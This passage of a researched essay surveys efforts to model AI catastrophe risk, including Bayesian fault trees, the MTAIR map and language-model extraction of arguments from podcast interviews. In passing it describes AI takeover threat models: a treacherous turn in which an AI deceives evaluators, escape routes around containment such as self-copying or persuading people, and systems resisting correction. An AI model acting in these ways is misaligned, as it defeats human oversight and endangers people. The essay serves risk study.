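- Bostrom thinks it is very difficult to give an AI human values. Goertzel thinks it is harder than teaching it most other things, but not extraordinarily hard.
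- Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, though people might not like them.

The probabilities below are Baum and colleagues' guesses at what follows from Bostrom's arguments and from Goertzel's. The last column shows the weight they gave Bostrom's side, with the rest going to Goertzel's.

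| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 4. People fail to make its goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| 5. It doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | |

With these weights the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, and with equal weights it is 26 percent. Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 100 percent for convenience, although they doubted that a seed AI was inevitable. They call their estimates tentative and say some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

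The totals are probably the least useful part. The table shows that Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's because his probability is 1.2 times as high for condition 3, 2.25 times for condition 4 and 1.9 times for condition 5. If the guesses are fair, Bostrom and Goertzel should spend most of their time discussing how hard it is to give an AI human values, and little on the treacherous turn.

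But that advice depends on the shape of the tree. One reason Baum and colleagues favoured the sordid stumble was that the AI of 2017 could learn to recognise faces but was far from able to deceive people with elaborate lies. By 2026, participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were worried that AI systems notice when someone is evaluating them. If Baum and colleagues put all their weight on the treacherous turn, their total would rise only from 25 to 30 percent, because deception affects only containment in their tree. Yet an AI that can deceive people about its values can also hide that their attempts to make its goals safe have failed. With an arrow from deception to condition 4, the treacherous turn would have a much larger effect on the total.

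The equal weighting also treats each man's answers as unrelated to one another, as Froolow's simulation did. If instead one of the two men is right about everything, and each is equally likely to be the one, the answer is the average of their totals, 31 percent.

Baum and colleagues do discuss one link between conditions. Cutting an AI off from the world makes it harder for it to escape, but may also keep it from learning what people value. Suppose isolation halves the probability that containment fails, from 0.6 to 0.3. If it also raises the probability of unsafe goals from Goertzel's 0.4 to 0.9, the product of the two probabilities rises from 0.24 to 0.27. Bostrom's probability of unsafe goals is already 0.9, so isolation can't raise it much. Even if it rises to 0.95, the product falls from 0.54 to 0.29. These figures are only illustrative, but they fit what the two men recommend. Bostrom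 proposed a single international project whose scientists would work in isolation, and Goertzel thought an open project would be safer.

### Cyberattacks, where some of the numbers have data

Nobody has records of AI takeovers from which to estimate the probability that containment fails, but there are records of cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian networks to model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each network combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a system and running malicious code there.

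The figures for a world without useful AI come from police forces, government agencies, security companies and case studies, and an expert reviewed each model. To add AI, Murray and colleagues used scores on two benchmarks, one of hacking competition puzzles and one of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The score is a parent of many other points in the network. An AI that can solve harder problems is likely to help with several steps, so the score links those steps as "alignment is hard" linked the three premises.

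The table entries that connect a score to real attacks are still opinions. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert made 50 estimates and then revised them after a discussion. All nine scenarios together needed thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts. On the one scenario the human experts had also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

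In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. They were lower for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts attributed this to AI tools misleading skilled attackers and getting in their way. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data had, which lowers the average by cutting off a long tail of very costly attacks. Someone who saw only the final figure might have mistaken this effect of how a language model expresses uncertainty for a finding about espionage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find out where they disagree.

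The workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe dealt mainly with misuse of this kind, along with some ways of losing control of AI. The participants saw serious limits to modeling even these risks. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. The number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. A detailed model based on thin data can give a false sense of accuracy, and a model that covers only some of the possible scenarios is likely to underestimate the total risk.

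The worst problem is checking the answer. Insurers can check flood models against records of past floods, but the catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The participants suggested partial checks, such as testing single links by experiment or seeing whether the conclusion holds when doubtful inputs change. They also expected to need several models with different structures. Two models could give different estimates of a risk but show that the same precaution would reduce it most, which would be enough for many decisions.

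### Does calculated confidence deserve any confidence?

In some industries, such as offshore oil and railways in Britain, operators write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their operations are safe enough. A safety case is much like an argument map of the AI dispute, except that it argues for safety rather than danger. Graydon and Holloway found twelve proposed methods for calculating how much confidence a safety case justifies, and five of the methods use Bayesian networks. The evidence for a method was usually one example in which it gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to these examples to see whether the methods could produce implausible answers.

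They succeeded with nine of the twelve methods, including three of the five Bayesian ones. Of the other three, two had no worked example to change, and the third had an unsuitable one. Some methods hid missing evidence or evidence that a system was unsafe. Averaging could have this effect. If confidence in a system is the average over 21 hazards, and one of them has not been addressed, confidence falls only from 100 to 95 percent. None of the five Bayesian methods had been tested empirically. Graydon and Holloway conclude that all such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system is safe to use.

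Six of the other methods use alternatives to ordinary probability, mostly Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. A probability of 50 percent can describe either a fair coin or a question you know nothing about, and the difference seems important in the AI case. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) likewise recommends tools other than probability, because there is so little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes. But Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to five of these six methods as well.

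In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply with a new method that they say avoids the counterexamples. An assessor calculates confidence only after checking the argument's logic and looking for objections that would defeat it. Bloomfield and Rushby have also mostly given up two simpler rules of their own. One was to multiply together the confidence in each supporting claim. The other was to add up the doubts about the claims and subtract the total from 1, which gives the lowest possible confidence however the claims are connected.

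For the three premises with a probability of 0.5 each, the doubts add up to more than 1, so that minimum is zero. The maximum is 0.5, the probability of any one premise. Independence gives 0.125 and the shared cause gives 0.365. The probability that all three premises are true therefore depends heavily on the links between them, as well as on their separate probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby found that both of the old rules gave very low confidence in the conclusion of any large argument, almost regardless of its content. The rules ignored why a claim has several supports. If two different kinds of test both suggest that a program is correct, the second should increase confidence, but multiplying lowers it. The new method has separate formulas for supports that check the same thing in different ways and for supports that cover different cases. Bensinger had made a similar complaint about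 forcing many lines of evidence for AI ruin into a deductive list.

### Would an adequate model be too hard to study?

All these networks start from people's judgments. A more ambitious model would simulate an AI pursuing a goal and show whether disaster follows. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would have to contain. They consider an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In their version, pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true.

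They compare the problem to a dispute about a rocket. Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still test Bob's argument, but not if the Moon in it stands still. In the same way, the usual argument for extinction leads to several conditions:

- The things people care about can't be basic elements of the model. If the AI simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying goals.
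- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle nearly everything around it.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way around restrictions. If its makers draw a chalk circle around a robot and tell it to stay inside, it might talk someone into acting for it, copy itself to a computer nearby, rub out the chalk, or do something they never thought of.
- Whoever made the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

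To prove anything with the model, experts would also have to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for toy problems and some forms of poker, but not for the real world. Each of the other conditions makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to prove anything about. Experiments are an alternative, but they might require building the powerful AI whose dangers are in question. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that scientists might be unable to assess the risk of extinction from AI with current methods, whether or not the risk is real.

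They haven't proved that no manageable model exists, and they consider only unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable. But their first condition shows what to expect of a Bayesian network. In Barrett and Baum's tree, "people fail to make the AI's goals safe" is a basic element with a number attached, much like an action labelled "harm". The tree can combine people's opinions about that condition with their opinions about the others and reveal inconsistencies among them, but it can't show whether safe goals are hard to specify.

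Kovarik and colleagues leave open the possibility of dividing the question into independent problems, each with a model simple enough to analyse. A Bayesian network can help divide it. If two claims are connected only through whether alignment is hard, researchers can study each claim separately, first assuming that alignment is hard and then assuming that it isn't.

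## What have attempts to map the whole AI risk debate produced?

To divide the question of AI risk into smaller problems, someone first has to list the problems and the links between them. Several people have tried this for large parts of the debate, often as volunteers. Their results depended partly on the tools they used.

### Argdown, Kialo and Analytica

Argdown is a way of typing an argument map as plain text, which a program then turns into a diagram. Part of the small attack graph of the AI dispute would look like this, with one supporting argument added:

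```
[Catastrophe]: Misaligned AI will probably cause a catastrophe.
  - <Correction>: People can correct AI systems as they fail.
    - <Resistance>: Capable systems will resist correction.
      + <Convergence>: Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running.
      - <Design>: People design AI, so it has no drive to resist.
```

A minus sign marks a line that attacks the one it is indented under, and a plus sign marks a line that supports it. The author can also write out the premises of any argument, so one file can combine a list of premises like Carlsmith's with a graph of attacks.

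Kialo is a website where people debate in public. Each debate is a tree with a thesis at the top, and every claim below it is a pro or a con for the claim above, so a fact that is relevant to five premises has to appear in five places. Analytica is a commercial program for building decision models, in which the links carry numbers or formulas.

| Tool | What a link means | Who can change the map |
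|---|---|---|
| Argdown | One claim supports or attacks another | Anyone with a copy of the text file |
| Kialo | A claim is a pro or con for the one above it | Anyone who joins a public debate, subject to its moderators |
| Analytica | One quantity helps to determine or estimate another | Anyone can try different inputs in a published model, but restructuring a large one requires a paid licence |

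The philosopher Gregor Betz used Argdown to map the main argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The central thesis in Betz (2017), *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and the orthogonality thesis is among the supporting claims. The resulting diagram, *TheCentralArgument Map*, also includes arguments about what people should do. One is that developing superintelligence is too risky. Another is that society won't prepare seriously until research is under way, so starting early leaves more time to get ready. Carlsmith's premises don't cover that kind of disagreement. But the file covers only one book and dates from April 2017, before most of the objections in this dispute were raised.

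*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, one person's public map, includes a later objection by Müller and Cannon that the standard argument is invalid. The map's format gives each inference its own point in the graph, so an arrow can attack the step from premises to conclusion without attacking the premises. The same person is also drafting a map of Chalmers's argument that AI will lead to superintelligence. According to *The Singularity*, which describes that draft, Chalmers later published a reply to 26 responses to the original article. Giving each response even two or three points would add 52 to 78 points to the map.

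*Arguments Map*, a newer project still in progress in 2026, is a set of linked notes in the program Obsidian. Its author hopes to turn them into a website where anyone can find their own position and see what follows from it. The author wants to weigh the evidence without bias, but also calls it "utterly ridiculous" not to consider AI a threat. Sceptics would probably want a say in which objections go on the map.

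### From a drawing to MTAIR

The largest effort grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). They wanted to show which hypotheses lay behind researchers' disagreements, and which scenarios and research approaches each hypothesis favoured.

One box in the map covers whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. People who think it will have more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to a mathematical proof of safety. People who instead expect a collection of separate AI services, as Eric Drexler does, can be more comfortable fixing faults as they appear. Readers can also follow some arrows to defer the question, for instance because nobody understands agency well enough to answer it.

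Cottier and Shah left out premises that seemed important but uncontroversial among AI safety researchers. One was the orthogonality thesis, which Müller and Cannon made the centre of their objection two years later. The diagram therefore shows what researchers in the field disagreed about in 2019, and it may lack the premise an outsider doubts. It also leaves out misuse, and a reader pointed out that it has no box for whether developers will be careful, which affects whether anyone can rely on them to fix faults as they appear.

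Readers also asked about particular arrows in Cottier and Shah's diagram. One of the two replied that, after a few months, they were no longer sure why one arrow was there, and that another possible arrow hadn't been important enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow in a Bayesian network is an assumption, but an arrow missing from this diagram might just have been left out to save space. In October 2021 a reader who had started to rebuild the diagram as a belief network found more arrows that seemed to be missing, and asked whether anybody still used it. The diagram was made in Google Drawings, which can't calculate anything or check a diagram for gaps.

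By then a larger team had begun to publish a successor, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR). The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University funded it for a year, and the members from outside the laboratory were volunteers. They planned to enlarge the map first and add probabilities later. According to *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, the map covers:

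- analogies, such as human evolution, and general beliefs about AI;
- the routes to high-level machine intelligence (roughly AGI), which determine when it might arrive;
- takeoff, meaning how fast AI's abilities grow and whether they jump;
- whether training produces systems that pursue goals of their own;
- whether safety research could help;
- failure modes, including takeovers and a more gradual loss of control.

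Most of these are modules, which open to show a smaller map. One branch starts with whether AI will be agent-like. If it is, it may try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed is a separate debate on the map. If it succeeds, its abilities could grow very quickly, leaving people little time to correct mistakes and making a catastrophe more likely.

Someone who expects a collection of AI services rejects the first step of this branch, while someone who thinks self-improvement would soon run into diminishing returns rejects the second. The map shows that they doubt a fast takeoff for different reasons. It also shows that neither has ruled out a catastrophe, because people could lose control gradually without a fast takeoff.

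### What the arrows leave out

An arrow from one claim to another in MTAIR's map means that information about the first affects the probability of the second. The first may cause the second, but it doesn't have to. For example, some people think the evolution of human intelligence is evidence about how quickly AI could improve, so the map can connect the two even though the first won't cause the second.

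The disadvantage is that these arrows, unlike those in an attack graph, don't show whether one claim counts for or against another. MTAIR's arrow from agency to self-modification has no plus or minus sign. One person may think an agent-like AI would want to improve itself, because greater ability would help it achieve its goals. Another may think it would hesitate, because the improved version might have different goals. Both would draw the same arrow. Small squares for "and", "or" and "not" make some relationships clearer, but for the rest a reader would need the numbers that the team planned to add.

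A mapmaker can easily record doubt about a claim by giving the claim a low probability, but doubt about a step from one claim to another is harder to record. Barnett and colleagues, for example, don't deny that natural selection produced creatures who love ice cream, only that this tells us much about training an AI. Their objection weakens an arrow, so it belongs in the formula behind the arrow, where someone looking at the diagram won't see it. The mapmaker could make it visible by adding a claim such as "evolution is a good guide to training". Either way, the map doesn't show that someone raised an objection, or whether anyone answered it.

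Neutral arrows have some merit because defenders and critics of the catastrophe case can both accept that agency matters to self-modification without conceding anything.

The team also decided against making the map a strict Bayesian network, because it would have needed too many probabilities and a mistake about which claims were independent could have meant redoing large parts of it. Analytica let them use formulas and continuous quantities instead. But Analytica doesn't easily support inference from evidence back to its causes, for example from a failed experiment to the claim that alignment is hard. Somebody would have to build that into the model.

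### The 2023 model

In 2023 members of the team published a model that anyone could run in a web browser. It was much narrower than the map, since its main part was Carlsmith's six premises. Users set the probability of each premise with a slider, and the model multiplies the probabilities. Users can then compare their results with those of Open Philanthropy's reviewers. The team hoped that a shared model would help people move beyond advocacy. They believed a shared model had done this in a dispute over oil platforms off California.

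Because the reviewers disagreed so much, the team added a second layer of uncertainty. For each premise, the model fits a curve to the spread of the reviewers' answers. It then draws values from the curves and multiplies them, much as Froolow did with the survey answers. About half the results were below 1 percent, and about a tenth were above 15 percent.

Froolow's results had seemed to show that the risk was lower than people thought, and the team explained why this is an illusion. They started with Carlsmith's own probabilities and gradually increased the uncertainty around them. The median result fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, but the mean hardly moved. For two uncertain quantities,

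mean of (x × y) = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y

where the covariance measures how far x and y rise and fall together. If they are independent, it is zero, and the mean of the product depends only on the two means.

For example, suppose you think each of six premises deserves a probability of either 40 or 80 percent, with equal chances and independently of the others. The mean for each is 60 percent, so the mean of the product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent. The median is 3.3 percent, from the case in which three premises get the low value and three get the high one. Now suppose you are less sure, and each premise deserves either 20 or 100 percent. The median drops to 0.8 percent, but the mean is still 4.7 percent. If you have to give a single probability of catastrophe, it should be the mean, so this extra doubt doesn't change your estimate. If the six premises were instead steps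 to survival, the same doubt would lower the median chance of survival and make catastrophe look more likely.

The team thinks Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's conclusion about alien civilizations isn't an illusion of this kind. The three wanted to know how likely it is that there are no other civilizations in the galaxy. That probability depends on the low end of the distribution, and greater uncertainty does put more of the distribution there.

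The model treats the answers to different premises as independent, which the team admits is probably wrong. If the answers are positively correlated, as they were in Froolow's survey, the model's mean is too low.

The team also let users adjust the result for "outside views", which are based on how similar predictions have turned out rather than on the steps to catastrophe. Past predictions of disaster have often been wrong, partly because people underestimate how hard others will work to prevent one, and futurists have a poor record in general. Comparing AI to a new species with superior abilities, however, suggests a higher risk. Users estimate how much risk these considerations imply by themselves, then choose how much weight to give them. With a simple weighted average, a 5 percent estimate from the premises with three times the weight of a 1 percent outside view gives 4 percent, while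 equal weights give 3 percent.

This adjustment lets a critic express a general distrust of long arguments, but it may count some reasons twice. Someone who doubts that AI will outperform people will already have given premise 1 a low probability, and will also find the comparison with other species unconvincing.

The MTAIR team ultimately wanted to address structural uncertainty by treating several conflicting models as competing experts and combining their answers. They suggested adding one model in which survival requires several things to go right, and another with fewer steps. But the 2023 version had only one detailed model, so it combined answers from the user, the reviewers and the outside views instead.

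The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that, after some 20 years of serious discussion, nobody had a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. In an online discussion of MTAIR's model, one participant argued that it qualified as one because it works through the process step by step, and that nobody expects an equation to predict whether a government will start a war. By that standard it is a model, but like Barrett and Baum's fault tree, it can only combine people's opinions.

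### What the workshop found

The team held a workshop on the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The participants had trouble with premise 3, that alignment is much harder. They took it to mean that at least one misaligned system exists and that any given system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Other systems may still be aligned, and people may be using them for defence, so giving premise 4 a probability requires averaging over very different situations. In some, aligned AI is already protecting people, or earlier accidents have led to a strong response. In others, a misaligned AI appears too suddenly for any response, or change is slow but every system is misaligned.

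The averaging gets harder at the next step. Suppose, for illustration, that people are equally likely to have good defences or not. If they do, the chance of a trillion dollars of damage is 10 percent, and the chance that this damage leads to disempowerment is 5 percent. If they don't, the chances are 90 and 60 percent. The probability of premise 4 is the average of 10 and 90, which is 50 percent. Once the damage has happened, there is a 90 percent chance that people had no good defences, so the probability of premise 5 should be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 60, or 54.5 percent. Someone who averaged 5 and 60 would get 32.5 percent, and would put the chance of both premises at 16 percent instead of 27.

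The trillion-dollar threshold was also a problem. It fits a scenario in which AI does visible damage on the way to taking over. It doesn't fit a quiet coup by manipulation and economic pressure, or a scenario in which people hand power to an AI that seems aligned and it gains resources legally until nobody can remove it. The participants also wondered whether spending on defence would count towards the trillion.

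Several of the terms turned out to contain disputed assumptions. Researchers define "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, "AGI" usually by its performance on a range of tasks, and APS systems by abilities that would help them gain power. Converting a forecast of one into a forecast of another requires a view on how much power intelligence brings and what might slow down the economy. Researchers also disagree about the order in which the three will arrive. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, while the forecaster Matthew Barnett, one of the critics from Mechanize, has put them between the two. Most published forecasts are about AGI, so an estimate for premise 1 can easily start from a forecast of the wrong kind of system.

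The participants wanted to split premise 3 into the chance that developers build misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also wanted to replace "advanced capability" with measurable skills, such as hacking, and to raise the weight of outside views from the default to match that of Carlsmith's premises. Another complaint was that the model omits catastrophes in which no AI seeks power, for instance because technology changes society too fast.

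These are mostly faults in Carlsmith's premises, and a better list would avoid some of them. But separating the scenarios requires more probabilities. If premises 4 to 6 each needed a separate probability in four scenarios, there would be 12 instead of 3, plus a probability for each scenario.

### How far the project got

MTAIR had planned to get probabilities from experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, one of the project's posts, explains why the team started with vocabulary instead. If experts mean different things by "high-level machine intelligence", there is little point in averaging their dates for it. The team designed an exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. They can add cards or put copies of one card in several groups. When the post appeared, the team had tested the exercise internally but not with outside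 experts, and hadn't found a clear way to present the results except through long discussion. Englander, one of the project's three leaders, wrote in a comment that they had not yet reached the formal elicitation or much of the quantitative part.

*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis on automating this kind of work, lists structured expert interviews among MTAIR's methods, which is hard to reconcile with the team's own account. Researchers outside the team commented on drafts of the map, but the 2023 model used probabilities that Open Philanthropy had collected, and MTAIR seems never to have published any from its own elicitation.

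The project appears to be inactive, although its end seems not to have been announced. The online profile of Sammy Martin, who worked on the map, includes the words "formerly of the MTAIR project". David Manheim, another of its leaders, works at ALTER, a research organisation in Israel. ALTER (2025) was inviting people to join a different project, on possible technical futures for AI. ALTER (2026) described work on technical standards, AI evaluations and biosecurity, and did not mention MTAIR.

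Labour was probably a large part of the problem. According to the thesis chapter, formalizing one argument takes 200 to 400 hours of expert time, and updating a model meant rebuilding nearly all of it. The hours figure seems to be an outsider's estimate. Englander said the team had neglected quite a few areas because everyone was busy with other parts of the map.

The team worked mainly from published arguments, so more staff would not have solved every problem. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports what experts in the field believe, points out that many of their opinions exist only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs. Many of the experts thought a takeover by misaligned AI was the main threat, but the researchers found more opposition to such standard views than they had expected.

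## Can language models build the map from what people have said?

MTAIR's volunteers struggled to find time even for published arguments, and people have said far more about AI in interviews than volunteers could listen to. Language models can process that much material. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used them to map eight years of conversations for *Why They Disagree*.

### From a podcast to premises

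Their source was Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests typically talk for two or three hours. They used nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026, and the work went in five steps:

1. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarise what a guest said about the risks and effects of AI. A third, GPT-4.1, compares both summaries with the transcript and writes a final one.
2. DeepSeek and Claude separately extract the guest's conclusions from that summary, with the chain of premises behind each. GPT-4.1 chooses between the two versions or merges them. (It has the last word in the later steps too.)
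3. The models label each conclusion by topic, and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. They pair each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one and ask whether one person could hold both. If so, the pair doesn't count as a disagreement.
5. For the remaining pairs, they look for claims in the two chains that can't both be true. A disagreement is a root if settling the others wouldn't make it go away.

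The models sort premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. A premise's type suggests what might settle a dispute about it. For example, measurement can settle a dispute about current facts, but people who want different things may have to bargain.

The models also mark whether the guest stated each premise or left it implicit. Across all topics, the models extracted 1,943 conclusions, usually with four to seven premises each. Of these conclusions, 76 percent rest on at least one implicit premise. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left about a third of their causal claims and more than 40 percent of their value judgements implicit.

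### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The AI researcher Yann LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He says superintelligence won't arrive all at once, so developers can build something as smart as a cat, add guardrails and work up from there. He expects many groups to have AI, so good systems can stop rogue ones. He also argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that engineers made turbojets safe by refining them for decades, without first discovering a general principle of safety.

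The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that permanently controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever written would need to stay free of bugs for a century or more, even while modifying itself, and there would be no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

The models found seven disagreements between the two chains and called three of them roots:

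- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (A forecast.)
- Can good AIs make the failures of bad ones recoverable? (A causal claim.)
- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about disasters that allow no second chance? (A fact.)

The other four, including whether guardrails can reliably make an AI obey, supposedly depend on the first.

Someone who had listened to both interviews might be grateful for so short a list, but I-beam precision it is not.

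The first root disagreement pairs LeCun's premise that superintelligence will emerge gradually with Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, but both could be true. Even if the two men agreed that progress would be gradual, Yampolskiy would still deny that anyone can guarantee bug-free software, so the four dependent disagreements would probably remain. The other two roots both involve Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, and they look like one disagreement about whether people could recover from the worst failures. A better list might also include the question of how much safety is enough, since Yampolskiy wants a guarantee and LeCun never offers one.

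Koçak and colleagues add that this disagreement isn't about values, because both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. That is very likely true, but the researchers supplied the premise about values themselves, as neither chain includes one.

### What 9,182 comparisons found

On existential risk there were 209 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Matching each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker gives 9,182 pairs. The models judged 82 percent of these pairs to be real contradictions, compared with 26 percent of the pairs on AI's effects on human relationships. The table shows what the roots were about and how common each type of premise was in the chains.

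| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Guests therefore disagreed about what causes what and what will happen, but seldom about the many facts they cited. One optimistic conclusion can appear in more than a hundred pairs, so the 9,182 pairs contain much less information than 9,182 independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs, and every gap in the table held up except the one for definitions.

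The low figure for values fits a separate project in which experts who disagreed about AI risk talked for months. It may not hold for people who don't appear on a podcast about science and technology. It also depends on how the researchers classified disputes about evidence, since their scheme has no category for them. Andreessen's complaint that the catastrophe case is untestable counts as a disagreement about facts when the models compare it with Yudkowsky's argument. In some other pairs, a dispute over whether anyone can assign probabilities to such risks counts as a disagreement about values.

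The models also grouped chains that rely on the same causal story, which reduced the arguments about existential risk to 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic mechanisms. The most common pessimistic mechanism, given by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence will pursue goals that have no place for humans. The most common optimistic one, given by 10 speakers, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Conversations from 2018 count as much as those from 2026, so some of these 10 speakers may no longer hold that view.

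According to Koçak and colleagues, the main division is between design and emergence. It's encouraging that the same division appears in both hundreds of hours of talk and the small attack graph, where it separated D from E.

Still, 70 mechanisms in two lists are not yet an argument map. The researchers matched the lists by hand, under headings such as whether anyone can engineer an AI's motives, but no arrows show which mechanism answers which. For example, four speakers argue, much as Müller and Cannon do, that a truly intelligent system would also reason about ethics, and the lists don't show whether any pessimist had a reply. The counts don't measure an argument's strength either. Six of the twelve optimistic mechanisms about alignment and control come from a single chain each, but one of those six could be the best argument of all.

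### What the human checks tested

Two doctoral students read 30 of the final summaries and extracted the conclusions and premises themselves. They then checked the models' chains for the same summaries for anything made up or missing, and said whether they were satisfied. In November 2025, at least one of them had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. After the researchers improved the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. They found nothing made up and one conclusion missing.

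This is good evidence that the models can turn a clear summary into a list of premises, but the test was fairly easy. The second round used the same 30 summaries as the first, and accepting a finished chain is easier than producing the same one independently. One student, for example, had listed Andrew Ng's view that AI would concentrate wealth and power as a separate conclusion, while the models had made it a premise for something else. The student accepted the difference as reasonable.

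The students didn't check the summaries against the interviews, so they couldn't have noticed if a model had dropped a guest's qualifications. They also didn't check the models' judgments about which pairs contradict each other, which disagreements are roots, or how to group the mechanisms. The evidence for those judgments is how often the models agreed. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict 74 percent of the time, but put it in exactly the same place only 60 percent of the time. Models trained on similar text can also agree on a mistake, as they may have with LeCun and Yampolskiy.

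Implicit premises are the hardest part to check. The models interpret speakers as intending to be coherent, and add whatever premises the argument needs. Andreessen never stated six of the ten premises in his chain. The last of the six, that arguments for existential risk from AI are unfounded speculation, is also the conclusion, so the models have made his argument circular.

Another of the six, that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, is a fair guess, but nobody said it. The models then recorded a disagreement about forecasts between it and Yudkowsky's claim that an escaped AI could improve itself until it was able to kill everyone.

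### From Carlsmith's report to a Bayesian network

The chains from the podcast have no probabilities. Meyer (2025) tries to add them in a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, which describes a prototype meant to formalize an argument in minutes. The earlier estimate of how long this takes by hand comes from the same thesis.

As the chapter *AMTAIR* explains, a language model first reads a text and writes out its causal claims in Argdown. A program then lists every probability that a Bayesian network with this structure would need. Someone can correct the structure before a language model fills in the probabilities. The program then draws the network, coloured from red for unlikely to green for likely.

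In this version of Argdown, a plus sign means that one thing causes another, and the model's instructions omit the minus sign that marks an attack. Thorstad objects that an AI with a use for power might still not seize it. The model can record such an objection only as another cause or as a lower probability, so the map shows what an author thinks will happen but not the dispute about it.

The system drew a network of 23 points and 29 links from Carlsmith's report. The network needed more than 100 probabilities. Carlsmith's six premises supply six of them, and the model had to estimate most of the others. For example, it estimated a 90 percent chance that companies deploy a possibly misaligned AI if incentives are strong and the AI deceives them, and a 30 percent chance if neither is true.

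It's easy to forget where such numbers came from. Meyer uses the network to estimate the effect of requiring companies to certify their systems as safe, and attributes a 70 percent chance that they deploy a misaligned system to Carlsmith's original model. None of Carlsmith's six probabilities is 70 percent. The conclusion that certification would cut the risk from about 5 percent to 1.2 percent therefore depends a good deal on an estimate that Carlsmith didn't make.

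The network also has plainer errors. It gives permanent disempowerment of humanity a probability of 20.8 percent, which is the product of Carlsmith's first three premises. It should be the product of the first five, or 5.4 percent. The table for catastrophe gives it a 95 percent chance if disempowerment happens and none otherwise, so running the network would give an overall risk of about 20 percent, about four times the 5 percent printed beside the table.

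The warm-up example, a three-point network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, also contains an error. It gives the sprinkler a 44.8 percent chance of being on and the grass a 32.2 percent chance of being wet. The network's own tables give 32.2 percent for the sprinkler and about 45 percent for the grass, so the two numbers seem to have been swapped. A program could catch both errors by recalculating every figure from the tables. It couldn't catch the 70 percent, which is consistent with the figures around it but isn't Carlsmith's.

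### No correct map to test against

Evaluating the system requires knowing what it should have produced. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, shows why this is difficult using a two-sentence argument that advanced AI will probably seek to preserve itself and acquire resources, and that without careful alignment these drives could be catastrophic for humanity.

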